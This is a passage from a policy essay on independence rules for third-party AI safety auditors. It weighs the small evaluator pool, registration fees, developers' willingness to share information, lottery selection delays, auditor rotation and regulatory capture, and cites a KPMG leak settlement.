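Strict rules shrink an already small pool of evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI, mostly at a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. If many of them own shares in AI developers or have recently worked for one, banning everyone with such ties could make good audits impossible for a year or two.

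The shortage is a much weaker argument against strict rules for lead auditors. If Illinois's law covered six developers, they would need six lead auditors a year, or fewer if one person could lead two audits. Even a field of a few hundred should include six qualified people who don't own shares in the company they would audit and haven't recently worked there. They could come from universities, government institutes or computer security firms, and specialists with conflicts of interest could advise them on narrow points.

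Registration costs money too. *AB 1405* (2025), from California's Senate Appropriations Committee, reported an agency estimate that the scheme in an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. The final law lets the agency set registration fees up to its reasonable costs. If it spent $5 million a year and recovered all of it from 100 auditors, each would pay $50,000. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a nonprofit with 20 staff might have to give up half a researcher's salary. A fee based on the auditor's revenue would be fairer and leave developers with more auditors to choose from.

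Developers may also share less with an evaluator they did not choose. Anthropic lets its staff talk freely to METR's team partly because it trusts METR. A law like Illinois's can force a company to hand over documents, but it can't make an engineer volunteer that a monitoring system often breaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators do what financial auditors do and draw an unfavourable conclusion from an unjustified refusal. This would work when a company withholds a document, but not when its staff don't mention a problem.

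Separation also takes time. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack started work at OpenAI on the evening they reached an agreement. A lottery followed by a check of everyone's interests could have delayed them by weeks, during which the developer's staff might have forgotten details and changed the systems involved. A regulator could avoid most of this delay by keeping a list of evaluators whose interests it has already checked and drawing from it after an incident.

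Rotation has a similar drawback. An evaluator who has spent a year inside Anthropic knows where the company keeps its records and which explanations don't make sense, and a replacement would have to learn this from scratch. Replacing half the team at a time would preserve some of that knowledge, but also some of the friendships that rotation is supposed to break up.

If a public body chose the evaluator, the developer would no longer control the choice, but the industry could try to influence the body. SB 813 already requires California's agency to include engineers from competing AI companies, alongside AI safety experts, in the working groups that advise on its standards. The agency needs the engineers' knowledge, and competitors may expose each other's self-serving suggestions. But they will have less reason to object to a standard that all of them can easily meet.

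Politicians can also weaken a public body. The White House let Sacks advise on AI while he and his firm held hundreds of investments in related companies. A federal board that chose AI evaluators would be an obvious place for a president to appoint someone with similar investments. The board would be harder for politicians to control quickly if its members served fixed, overlapping terms and a compulsory levy funded it.

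Employees of the accounting board have leaked confidential information to a firm it inspects. The audit firm KPMG hired people from the board, and between 2015 and 2017 it obtained lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. One board employee who passed on information was hoping for a job at KPMG. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle charges over the leaks and over cheating in internal exams. A similar board for AI would have to recruit from the same few hundred people as the evaluators and developers it oversaw, so it would need a cooling-off period for its own inspectors.
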